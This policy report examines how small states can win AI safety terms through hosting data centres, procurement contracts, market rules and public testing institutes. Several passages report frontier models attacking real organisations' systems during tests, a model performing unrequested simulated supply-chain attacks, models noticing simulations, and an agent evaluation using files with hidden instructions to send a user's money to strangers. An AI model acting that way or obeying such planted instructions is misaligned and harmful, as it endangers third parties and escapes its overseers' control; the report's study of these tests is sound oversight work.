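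The American terms have some value for safety, because stealing weights or renting chips anonymously is harder at a guarded site with known customers. But nothing published requires OpenAI to test a model before running it in Abu Dhabi, to tell the Emirati authorities about an incident, or to practise a shutdown. The closest thing to a safety clause is in an earlier binding assurance agreement, which Microsoft and G42 signed in 2024 with the backing of both governments. It covered responsible AI as well as security, but its main purpose was to assure the US government that G42 could be trusted with American technology, and it does not bind OpenAI.

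In Chatham House's view, the UAE aligned itself from a position of strength, and the July rule supports that reading. But the UAE used its leverage for access, and there is no public sign that it asked for anything on safety. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a developer would have refused such a request.

### How much of OpenAI's capacity is at stake

A host's leverage depends partly on how much the developer would miss the site. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's commitments at about 30 gigawatts. Stargate UAE's share of that total is

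1 / 30 ≈ 3.3%

Plans of this size change often, so the table also gives the share if OpenAI ends up with only 10 gigawatts, the original goal for Stargate in the United States. The last row is for the Norwegian site OpenAI announced in July 2025.

| Site | Capacity | Share of 30 GW | Share of 10 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | 0.2 GW | 0.7% | 2% |
| Stargate UAE, complete | 1 GW | 3.3% | 10% |
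| Stargate Norway, first stage as announced | 0.23 GW | 0.8% | 2.3% |

These are upper limits, because they assume that OpenAI uses all of each site. The full 5-gigawatt campus would equal a sixth of OpenAI's planned capacity, but other American companies are due to share it.

The site matters more in the short run. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and 200 megawatts is about a tenth of that. Losing that much would hurt a company for as long as it was short of chips. By the time the first gigawatt is finished, OpenAI should have far more capacity elsewhere, and the same 200 megawatts will matter less. G42's construction teams are already mobilising for the next phase. The UAE would therefore do best to attach a condition to that phase while developers still want the capacity quickly.

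### Norway and Singapore

Norway has cold air and plentiful hydropower, and electricity in the north is among the cheapest in Europe. The British company Nscale and the Norwegian group Aker planned to build OpenAI's Stargate Norway near Narvik, with 230 megawatts at first and 290 more to follow. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to rent $6.2 billion worth of computing capacity from the same partners in Narvik. Norway could therefore lose one tenant without losing the site, which makes its threat to be strict with any single developer more believable.

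Opening early matters more to a data centre developer than cheap power. A 1-gigawatt site running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so if Norway's price per kilowatt-hour is 3 cents below a rival's, the developer saves about $260 million a year. But if the site costs $30 billion, as Stargate UAE does, and the developer has to earn that back in five years, the investment costs $6 billion a year, or $500 million for each month that the site stands idle. Opening one month earlier is therefore worth almost two years of savings on power. Conditions that the developer can meet during construction, such as installing a shutdown system, are thus far less likely to drive it away than a safety review that delays the opening.

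Since 2025 Norwegian law has required data-centre operators to register with the communications authority, Nkom, and to state who owns and runs each centre and what kinds of digital service it provides. Operators must also keep their centres secure and prepare for emergencies, and Nkom supervises them. Other rules deal with grid connections and the reuse of waste heat. None of these duties concerns AI safety, and the register lists data centres but not the computing jobs they run.

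Norway already has the office, the legal duty and the list of operators that a compute register would need. Parliament or the ministry could add a question about training runs above a threshold. Norway has also been willing to treat some kinds of computing differently. In June 2025 the government announced plans for a temporary ban on new data centres that mine cryptocurrency with the most power-hungry methods, because it saw little benefit to Norwegian society. By the same reasoning, the government could require more of a site that trains frontier models than of one that stores bank records.

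Singapore has little land and imports most of its energy. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and since 2022 has chosen operators through competitions. More than twenty applicants entered the first round, and 80 megawatts of capacity went to four of them: Microsoft, the American operator Equinix, the Chinese-founded operator GDS, and a partnership between AirTrunk and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. A second round opened in December 2025 with at least 200 megawatts on offer.

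The published criteria concern efficiency, green energy and what the applicant will do for Singapore's economy, including its position as an AI centre. The main measure of efficiency is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = total energy used by the site / energy used by the computers

Singapore asks data centres for a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.25 or less, so cooling and other overheads may add at most a quarter to the electricity the computers use. Operators accept this expensive requirement because they want to be in Singapore. Singapore does not ask applicants in its data centre competition to report large training runs or model incidents.

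Singapore separately issued voluntary guidelines on the security and resilience of cloud services and data centres in 2025, after a 2023 outage interrupted banking. A 2024 amendment to its Cybersecurity Act provides for binding standards and incident reports from major providers. Like the Norwegian rules, these measures protect the service from failure or attack. Hosting a model that behaves dangerously on a reliable server would not breach them.

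A competition is still the best way for any of the three states to add a safety condition. Applicants make their promises before they build, the state can compare them, and neither side has to make threats. Singapore could award points to companies that agree to report incidents and hold a yearly shutdown drill. But its two rounds total 280 megawatts, less than 1% of OpenAI's planned capacity, so it could influence how companies run sites in Singapore but would have little influence over what they train elsewhere.

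### Developers choose another country

Demand for data centres can move quickly, as it did in Singapore. While the country was refusing new ones, operators built a large cluster in Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia and close enough to serve Singaporean customers. Singapore kept its land and electricity but lost any say over the sites. A safety condition that burdened operators as much as a refusal would probably have the same result.

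Neighbouring host states could agree on the same minimum terms, so that developers couldn't avoid them by moving from one state to another. A condition would also be less likely to drive a developer away if it matched something the developer already does in California, since the company would then only have to send the host a copy of a report it already produces.

### The supplier stops the chips

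The United States can leave a host country with a data centre and no chips to put in it. A November rule brought back licence requirements for chips in Singapore. Non-American operators promised electricity in the country's most recent data-centre competition now also need American licences for the chips that would use it. The rule may also affect the winners of the first round, because one of them, ByteDance, is Chinese, and anyone who supplies it with enough computing power needs a licence.

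The American government could use this power against a safety condition it disliked. If the UAE insisted on inspecting OpenAI's servers, for instance, Washington could call the inspection a security risk and let G42's approval expire in April. Existing chips would keep working, but the world's AI computing capacity is growing so quickly that they would soon be a small, outdated share of it. A host should therefore clear an inspection plan with Washington before proposing it to a developer. An agreement to send incident reports to both governments would be easier to reach.

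### The site is attacked

The war that began in February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran turned data centres into targets. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf neighbours that host American forces, and in March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Reuters reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later. In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map. Two people familiar with the project confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

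Emirati officials have since been revising the project. Four people told Reuters that the single campus will probably become a network of data centres across the country. The first phase is to go ahead at the original site with added protection. Officials are considering drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and may put the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 says work is going as planned. Nobody has published what the changes will cost or how long they will take.

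The attacks weaken the UAE's bargaining position. Gulf states had long sold themselves as safe places to invest, and Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat, called the conflict an "economic earthquake" for them. A developer can now ask for a discount or a guarantee before it agrees to anything else. The UAE also depends more on American air defence than it did before the war, so it has more to lose in a dispute with Washington.

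The redesign would also make safety conditions harder to enforce. Inspectors would have to visit many sites, including military ones, and a developer could split one training run across several sites. The UAE could address split runs by counting linked data centres as one, as the American rule does. Shutdown is a harder problem because the plans include more backup power. The government could no longer stop a site by disconnecting it from the grid and would need the operator's cooperation, which is a reason to agree on and practise a shutdown procedure before the new sites open.

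## Using government purchases and market rules

A state that hosts no data centre can still write safety terms into its contracts for AI services. It can also set rules for everyone who sells AI in its market, which gives it more leverage because a developer that refuses loses every customer in the country. In both cases, the outcome depends on how much the developer values the sales and how badly the state needs the product.

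### How a purchaser sets terms

A government usually starts with a tender, a public invitation to bid for a contract. Suppose Norway's health ministry wants an AI assistant for hospitals. It can list minimum requirements, which every bid has to meet, and award criteria, which earn a bid points. If handing over safety test results is a minimum requirement, a developer that refuses is disqualified. If it only earns points, the developer can refuse and make up the lost points with a lower price. A minimum requirement is useful only if at least one good supplier will accept it, so the ministry should ask suppliers before setting one.

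The contract then makes the winning bidder's promises legally binding. Audit rights let the ministry or an outside firm check that the supplier keeps them, and a termination clause lets the ministry leave without paying for the remaining years. Governments often buy through a cloud company or a reseller, which cannot make promises for OpenAI or Anthropic, so the contract must require the seller to get matching promises from the developer.

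Procurement law limits what the ministry can ask for. Under EU rules, which Norway also follows, a requirement must relate to what the government is buying. That rule clearly allows the ministry to require test results for the model that hospitals will use, but it probably doesn't allow a demand that the developer delay training its next model.

Japan has put much of this into practice. Its 2026 guideline for government purchases of generative AI requires sellers to complete check sheets on testing. Officials verify a system before release and again after a major model update, and suppliers have to report incidents. The guideline creates no legally enforceable duty, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take such ministry guidance to mean "obey". The guideline covers only companies that sell to the government.

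Financial supervisors can set purchasing terms for private buyers too. The UAE's central bank has told the institutions it licenses to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cyber security every year. This is guidance too, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. Singapore and Switzerland, which also have large financial sectors, could ask for safety test results in the same way without passing a new law.

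### A draft clause and what vendors already offer

The Norwegian ministry's clause could look like this in outline:

1. Before first use and before each major update, the supplier provides the results of its tests for help with cyber attacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, and resistance to human control. It states who ran each test and whether the model's safeguards were on.
2. The supplier notifies the ministry within 72 hours of learning that someone has stolen the model's weights, that the model has reached systems outside its test environment, or that its main safeguards have failed. This applies even if the hospitals' own service keeps working normally.
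3. The supplier gives 30 days' notice of a major update, and the ministry may keep the old version during that time.
4. Once a year, an independent auditor checks the supplier's records of tests and incidents.
5. If a government orders the supplier to stop the service, the supplier gives as much notice as the law allows, returns the ministry's data and refunds unused fees.
6. If the supplier withholds a result or misses a notice, the ministry may keep back a tenth of the yearly fee. After a second breach, it may end the contract without penalty.

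Vendors already offer some of this. The leading American developers publish test results in a "system card" with most major releases. In their contracts, they usually promise business customers a warning if a breach exposes the customer's own data, and customers can often see security audit reports in confidence. Developers also tend to announce model retirements in advance.

A ministry would have to negotiate harder for notice of incidents that do not affect its data, and for an outside check of safety tests. The 72-hour deadline for notice should help, because New York's RAISE Act will set the same deadline for critical safety incidents from January. Standard contracts tend to cap a supplier's liability at roughly a year's fees, so it matters that the ministry can withhold part of the fee without going to court. To judge the test results, the ministry would need help from a public testing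 institute or a specialist firm.

### How much one contract matters to OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion in late November 2026. A state that spends $100 million a year with the company would account for

$100 million / $50 billion = 0.2%

OpenAI earns $100 million in about 17 and a half hours, but that is a large purchase for a small state. It would pay for more than 400,000 subscriptions for a year at $20 a month each.

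If ten states each spent $100 million and negotiated together, their $1 billion would be 2% of OpenAI's annual revenue. That is enough to get a senior executive's attention, but OpenAI could afford to lose the business.

These sums limit what a buyer can ask for. Sending existing test results and incident reports to one more recipient might cost OpenAI a few million dollars a year, so even a single state has a reasonable chance of getting them. Delaying a new model by four weeks would cost about $385 million if OpenAI lost a tenth of its revenue of roughly $960 million a week during the delay. One state's contract is too small to outweigh that, but ten states' contracts together could if OpenAI needed a full year to replace them. While computing capacity is scarce, though, OpenAI could probably sell the freed capacity to other customers sooner. If that took three months, refusing would cost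 it $250 million, which is less than the cost of the delay, so it would do better to refuse.

### National deals so far

Several small states have made national agreements with AI developers, mostly to give their people access to AI tools. OpenAI's programme for partner countries includes nationwide access to ChatGPT in the UAE, as Chatham House notes. OpenAI announced this in May 2025 together with the Stargate data centre. In February 2025 Estonia agreed with OpenAI to bring an education version of ChatGPT into its secondary schools, starting with two year groups that September. Iceland's education ministry began a pilot with Anthropic in November 2025 that gave hundreds of teachers access to Claude. In Singapore, OpenAI opened an office in 2024 and promised up to $1 million to a national AI programme, partly for datasets in South-east Asian languages.

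The public announcements cover access, training and local languages. None commits the developer to share unpublished test results, report incidents or accept an audit. The full contracts are mostly secret, so they may contain other terms. A safety term is clearly possible, since Britain's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI, though not legally binding, provides for sharing technical information with the British testing institute.

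These deals may give a small state more leverage than its spending alone would. Supplying a whole country's school system is good publicity for a developer, and a country of 400,000 or 1.4 million people can introduce a product everywhere within a year or two. A government should ask for incident notices before the announcement, when the developer most wants that publicity.

### Rules for a whole market

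A regulator can stop sales to every customer in its territory, including private companies. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The company restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check for Italian users and a form that let people across Europe object to the use of their data in training. This is limited evidence of small states' leverage over AI safety, because the changes were inexpensive and concerned privacy, and Italy has ten times as many people as Singapore.

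There are no public figures for OpenAI's revenue in each small state. One can make a rough estimate by assuming that each state's share of the company's revenue equals its share of world output.

| Sales at stake | Yearly value | Share of OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One state's contract | $100 million | 0.2% |
| Ten states buying together | $1 billion | 2% |
| All sales in Singapore (rough estimate) | $250 million | 0.5% |
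| All sales in the EU (rough estimate) | $9 billion | 18% |

The UAE's economy is about the size of Singapore's, so its market would be worth a similar amount. Singapore's figure is probably higher because its companies use AI heavily, but even tripling it would give only 1.5%. The Netherlands accounts for about 1% of world output and has significant influence only through the EU.

### What the EU AI Act requires now

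The AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also evaluate them (including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour), reduce the risks they find, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Act requires these reports "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. It presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's threshold, but a developer can argue that its model is an exception.

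These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to bring older ones into line. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, access models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On a turnover of $50 billion, that would be $1.5 billion, or fifteen of the $100 million contracts. The Act uses the previous year's turnover, which for a fast-growing company is lower than the current year's.

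The Office normally asks for information first. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can evaluate the model itself and request access to source code if the answers are insufficient or its scientific panel issues a warning. At the extreme, the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", a spokesman said in September, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

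The EU has delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until 2 December 2027, and its rules for AI built into regulated products until 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National Law Review reports that the duties for general-purpose models stayed on their original timetable. Until August 2028, a Dutch hospital that buys AI built into a medical device therefore has to put its own safeguards into the contract.

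Enforcement has started with requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The Office is still small. In July the EU was adding 38 people to monitor the companies, according to Fortune (2026).

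The first hard case concerns the models that broke into other organisations' systems during tests last summer. OpenAI's reached Hugging Face, and one of Anthropic's gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Its questions include whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, a supplier could still agree by contract to report incidents at any stage, including tests before release.

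The Dutch government has little direct part in this, because the AI Office supervises the developers. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), recent amendments known as the AI Omnibus gave the Office sole supervision of most AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, and the Office will receive the serious incident reports for them. A Dutch regulator may therefore learn of an incident with ChatGPT from Brussels. The Netherlands can still lend experts, vote on changes to the law and press the Commission to act. Dutch companies that build products on a model can also report the model's developer through a dedicated channel.

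### What developers have changed

Market rules have most clearly changed what developers document and disclose. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out ways to comply with the EU's AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and neither Meta nor any major Chinese developer appears on the European Commission's list of signatories. Companies that have not signed must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

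Signatories must keep a safety framework, a document listing the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them, and send each update to the AI Office. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of such frameworks from twelve developers and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' own accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the significant changes, and they left out weakenings more often than improvements.

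Anthropic has added a separate compliance framework with an itemised list of changes, and its promise to justify updates within 30 days closely follows the wording of California's law. Legislation has therefore changed at least one company's paperwork, but Zhu found no sign that the promises themselves have become stronger. The comparison mostly covers the period before the AI Office could impose fines, so it cannot show the effect of enforcement. An AI model also did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently.

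No developer has publicly said that the Act led it to delay a release or strengthen a safeguard. Companies rarely explain these decisions in full, so the Act may still have had such effects.

How much European rules help Singapore and the UAE depends largely on whether those rules change the model itself. Schwab and colleagues report that some people think a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documentation only for Europeans. Others argue that the Code's safety measures apply to the model, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. If they are right, a better safeguard built for Europe would also protect users in Singapore, at no cost to its government. Italy's 2023 case fits both views, because OpenAI limited the age check to Italy but offered the objection form more widely.

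### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

Schwab and colleagues searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills in their twenty jurisdictions up to 30 July 2026, using AI models to help extract the text. They looked for four things: duties to assess large-scale risks, tests of models, prohibitions and the means to detect breaches, and serious incident reports. They also recorded where a completed search found nothing, and outside experts checked the results for each country.

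Of 382 relevant provisions found in 101 documents, only 85 are binding. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, while half of the jurisdictions have none of their own. Of 136 provisions on testing, only six are in binding law, and 90 allow or require organisations to assess themselves. Most of the 127 bans concern what people do with AI, and only 24 concern what a model can do, which testers could check before release.

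Singapore has 27 provisions, and its testing guidance is detailed but voluntary. The UAE has 32, but only two are binding, both of them data protection rules in a Dubai financial zone. Switzerland has one relevant document, which an expert reviewer attributed to the country's reliance on the reach of the EU's AI Act. The study did not map the Netherlands or Norway separately.

South Korea is the most useful comparison for a state outside the EU. Its 2025 law creates binding duties for developers, and a decree limits the strictest class to models that exceed 10²⁶ training operations and meet two further tests, for technical sophistication and severity of risk. The researchers list one of the law's articles among the few binding testing rules that apply to a model's developer, which seems to contradict their main finding that no such duty exists outside the EU. Korea has more than eight times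 Singapore's population and its own AI industry, so its law does not prove that Singapore could do the same.

The study covers only the text of the rules, so it cannot show whether anyone obeys them. It also leaves out defence and national security. Its categories come partly from EU law, which makes the EU's coverage look more complete. Even so, the method probably does not fully explain the low number of binding duties elsewhere. Singapore and the UAE have not tested whether developers would accept a binding rule in a small market.

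### When the seller refuses access

A developer can push back by keeping its best model out of the country. If OpenAI left a state that spends $100 million a year on its products, it would lose 0.2% of its revenue, while the state's hospitals and offices could lose a tool they use every day. A developer can also keep selling an older model there and withhold only the newest one.

In April 2026, Anthropic first gave access to Mythos Preview to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations, Chatham House reports. Britain's testing institute also got access. The EU had to ask for months before Anthropic agreed in June, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Most other governments did not get access. The EU's market and Britain's expertise may have helped them get access, but Anthropic could also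 have had other reasons.

The US licence order of June then led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable regardless of its customers' contracts, and some businesses lost the service mid-task. A second letter on 26 June let certain trusted partners use Mythos again, several days before international access to Fable returned. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Washington published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. They also cite reports that other leading developers have accepted the US government's right to approve customers for their most advanced systems.

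Buyers learned that ordinary plans for a supplier's failure do not cover this risk, because the supplier may be operating normally and still have no right to provide the service. A contract clause covering refunds and data reduces the damage. Only the US government can promise continued access, so a state that wants that promise has to negotiate with it as well as with the developer.

An open-weight model is a partial fallback, but it may be much weaker. In British and American government tests, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. A cyber security agency that had to switch to Kimi K3 would lose much of the ability to simulate attacks when checking its own defences. China could also stop its companies from publishing future versions.

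Market rules can also provoke retaliation outside AI. Stan reports that Donald Trump threatened tariffs after the EU fined Google. The EU can withstand more of that pressure than Singapore could, and a small state also has fewer allies who would share the cost of its domestic rules.

### Importing frontier AI or pooling purchases

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that countries outside the United States and China should import the best models through national framework agreements. Such an agreement would secure capabilities for the government and set guarantees for private companies' own contracts with the developer. Leicht considers ordinary subscriptions too unreliable because vendors keep changing prices and products, and customers can rarely enforce conditions.

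Leicht distinguishes three dangers. The vendor may raise prices or deliver a weaker product, and the best protection is software that lets the buyer change models easily. The vendor may also ration supply when computing capacity is short. Nobody can stockpile AI services, so the buyer should use several providers in different places. Finally, the vendor may cut the buyer off. A state can limit the damage with secure data centres for its most sensitive work and a less advanced developer in an allied country, but Leicht thinks full protection would be ruinously expensive.

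Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts more weight on creating other suppliers. It proposes that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others commit a fixed share of their public purchasing in certain fields and open their tenders to one another's companies. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on purchases, so the money is already in their budgets. Guaranteed orders would let suppliers borrow and invest, much as early airline orders helped Airbus. The proposal focuses on robots and industrial AI, especially in hospitals, power grids and telecommunications, where it matters who controls the system.

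Leicht warns that governments may force public offices to use poor domestic products, citing French officials' video-call software. The Brookings plan partly avoids this problem by accepting American or Chinese models where buyers can adapt them securely and cheaply, but it would still take years and cost several hundred billion dollars. World Trade Organization rules also limit discrimination against some foreign suppliers, with exceptions for security.

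Both proposals could make it easier to win frontier safety conditions in purchase contracts, though neither sets such conditions itself. A hospital system that can change models within weeks can credibly threaten to leave, and ten states with a common contract can offer more business. A shared framework agreement with several frontier developers looks like a more practical way to get incident reports and test results than waiting for new suppliers. It could include the draft clause and let each state place its own orders. The states would have to agree in advance not to drop the clause in exchange for a discount.

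Washington might object even to that. Brookings expects that countries setting up their own purchasing group could face restrictions on chips and cloud services, or pressure through security ties. It also cites a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that would bar members of the Pax Silica alliance from joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. The Netherlands is a member, so before any joint tender it should find out whether Washington would consider the tender a conflicting initiative.

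## Running an institute that tests AI models

A hospital buyer who obtains a developer's safety test results still needs someone to judge them. Several governments have set up public AI safety institutes for this work. The institutes test AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and study how to test them better. Singapore, which has had an institute since 2024, is the only one of the five main small states with its own seat in the institutes' international network. The Netherlands takes part through the EU.

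An institute costs far less than a data centre, and it is unlikely to provoke retaliation because it threatens nobody. But it has no power over a developer unless a law or contract provides some. It mainly produces information, which its own government can use and others may come to trust.

### Mandate, staff and money

The government first has to decide where the institute sits and whom it answers to. The Singapore AI Safety Institute is part of the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, and is overseen by a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Britain placed its AI Security Institute inside a ministry. A university can hire researchers and publish more easily than a ministry, but it is a worse place for secret material. IMDA is also responsible for growing Singapore's technology industry, so it both looks for faults in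 AI products and promotes their use.

Singapore's centre runs on a grant of S$50 million (about US$39 million) that began in October 2022. Aw's *Singapore to invest in and grow digital trust capabilities* reports that the grant covers five years, which averages S$10 million a year until about September 2027. The grant also pays for research on privacy and other subjects, so the testing institute receives only part of it, though IMDA may add its own money. If a specialist costs S$300,000 a year with overheads, S$10 million would pay for 33 specialists and leave almost nothing for computers.

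The institute's public description doesn't include a staff count or a separate budget. The list of 70 contributors to a joint test it led in 2025 is one clue to its size. The names seem to follow the order of the countries, and the first twelve appear to be Singapore's.

Britain started its institute with £100 million in 2023. By 2025 the institute had about £66 million a year (US$89 million) and more than 100 technical staff. The government plans to invest another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That addition is about four times Singapore's five-year grant.

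Computing power can be a smaller expense than staff. In one part of the 2025 joint test, each model made ten attempts at each of 119 hacking tasks. It could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt, so the most a full run could use was

119 × 10 × 2.5 million ≈ 3 billion tokens

At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the run would cost about $30,000. Newer models can usefully work on a task for much longer, which raises the cost. An institute also needs a few servers of its own to run open-weight models.

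### Secure facilities, agreements and choice of tests

A secure facility protects developers' confidential material from thieves and keeps the model under test away from outside systems. This isolation proved very important in 2026. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" during the British institute's tests. For a later test, the institute had another AI model simulate the entire environment, so that no action could reach a real computer. A small state could use the same method, which costs less than building a realistic isolated network, but a model may notice the simulation and behave differently.

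An agreement with a developer should specify when testers get the model, how long they keep it, which safeguards are off and who may see the results. The US institute's first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The right to publish also matters. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent only if testers can use their own judgement and report findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers. Testers must also be able to repeat their tests on later models, which a one-off agreement does not guarantee.

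A small institute gains little by repeating British hacking tests. Singapore has specialised in languages and in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It worked with Japan to translate safety tests, with Canada to check how consistently AI models grade answers in different languages, and with South Korea to test whether agents leak data during routine work. Language tests are relevant to catastrophic misuse because if a safeguard fails in Telugu, anyone with translation software can get around it.

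After testing a model, the institute has to choose what to publish. Canada's institute recommends openness about aims and methods but would withhold details that could help an attacker, such as test questions about biological weapons, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The developer also needs time to fix a weakness before the institute publishes it.

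### What each level of access reveals

Testers who use the public interface get the same finished model as any customer. If it refuses to write a computer virus, they cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or a filter blocked the answer. They need a version with reduced safeguards to find out. Early access gives the developer a chance to act on the findings before release, and internal documents show what the company already knew.

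| Level of access | What testers can find | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether safeguards hold for ordinary users, including in local languages | Abilities that the filters hide |
| Early release | The same, before customers have the model | Changes the developer makes after the test |
| Reduced safeguards | What a thief, or a user who gets past the filters, could do with the model | How well the finished product blocks misuse |
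| Internal documents | Known incidents, and gaps in the developer's own tests | Anything the developer did not record or share |

A tester may have several of these at once. The British institute examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and with its cyber filters off. The institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that the model carried out simulated attacks nobody had asked for, more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. The filters are meant to block this behaviour, so a tester using the public interface could easily have missed it.

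An institute can also download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and study its internal workings without asking anyone for permission.

Test results can still be useful after a model is released. The British AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an institute that tests a closed model on its release day can give local hospitals and banks several months' warning before anyone can download a model with similar hacking ability.

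### Singapore's access so far

The public record suggests that Singapore has tested only models that were already available. For the network's second joint test, in early 2025, it led work in ten languages on five kinds of harm, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*. Anyone could download the two models used in the language tests, which were Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Launches New AI Safety Initiatives at Global AI Action Summit*.

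In June 2026, Singapore's IMDA and Microsoft agreed to "explore ways to access" frontier models for testing (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI models*). IMDA acknowledged that Microsoft is not a leading frontier developer but noted that it has its own models and sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's through its cloud. Microsoft probably cannot give Singapore access to either company's unreleased models without that company's consent.

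Anthropic signed its own memorandum with Singapore on 14 October. It covers safety, model evaluation, responsible adoption and incident response, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026). The company promised technical exchanges. But Koh's *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety and security* (2026) reports that Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for Asia-Pacific, said Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models. Sellitto added that any organisation could apply to Anthropic's verification programme for cyber security work.

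No published agreement gives Singapore early access to OpenAI's or Google's models, and none of its published tests involved a closed model with reduced safeguards or a developer's internal documents. Its memorandum with Anthropic offers the best chance of getting more access, since the two sides have already agreed to discuss evaluation. Singapore could ask for a modest addition, such as a week to test each new model in Malay and Tamil.

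### A joint test of AI agents

In July 2025 institutes from nine of the network's ten members, all but the United States, ran its third joint test. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one led by Britain on hacking. The report does not name the models because the main aim was to learn how to test agents.

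For Singapore's strand, the institutes gathered 156 tasks, mostly from seven public test collections, and Kenya added new ones on phishing and impersonation. The institutes translated the tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group was innocent but risky, such as a request to post a set of tweets, one of which contained a password.

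Singapore ran two models as agents in nine languages, for a total of 2,808 runs, on Moonshot, its open-source testing platform (unrelated to the Chinese developer). The agents used imitation tools, so their attempts to transfer money had no real effect. Two other models then judged whether each run was safe, and people who spoke the language made their own judgements.

| Model | Role | Result, from the lowest language to the highest |
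|---|---|---|
| A: larger, closed | Agent | Passed 33–57% of tasks (average 46%) |
| B: smaller, open-weight | Agent | Passed 14–35% of tasks (average 23%) |
| C: large, closed | Judge | Disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks |
| D: smaller, open-weight | Judge | Disagreed with people on 23–41% of tasks |

The previous joint test used conversations, and the best pass rates reached about 99%. Agents do seem harder to make safe, but their pass rates exaggerate the danger because they reflect competence as well as safety. An agent that failed an innocent task because it could not operate the tools often counted as a fail, and in English about 30% of innocent tasks ended in such failures.

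The sample was also small. If the 156 tasks are treated as a random sample, the margin of error for a pass rate of 46% is about

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156) ≈ 0.08

or eight percentage points either way. English did slightly better than the other languages overall, but that could be chance, particularly as each model did each task only once. The wider gap between the two agents is harder to explain that way.

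AI judges were mostly more lenient than people. One judge found nothing malicious in a task that asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so an institute that relies on automatic grading will miss the most in languages where it has the fewest speakers to check the grades. Some agents also wrote that they were in a simulation. One agent created a fake identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, then warned people to use such simulations responsibly.

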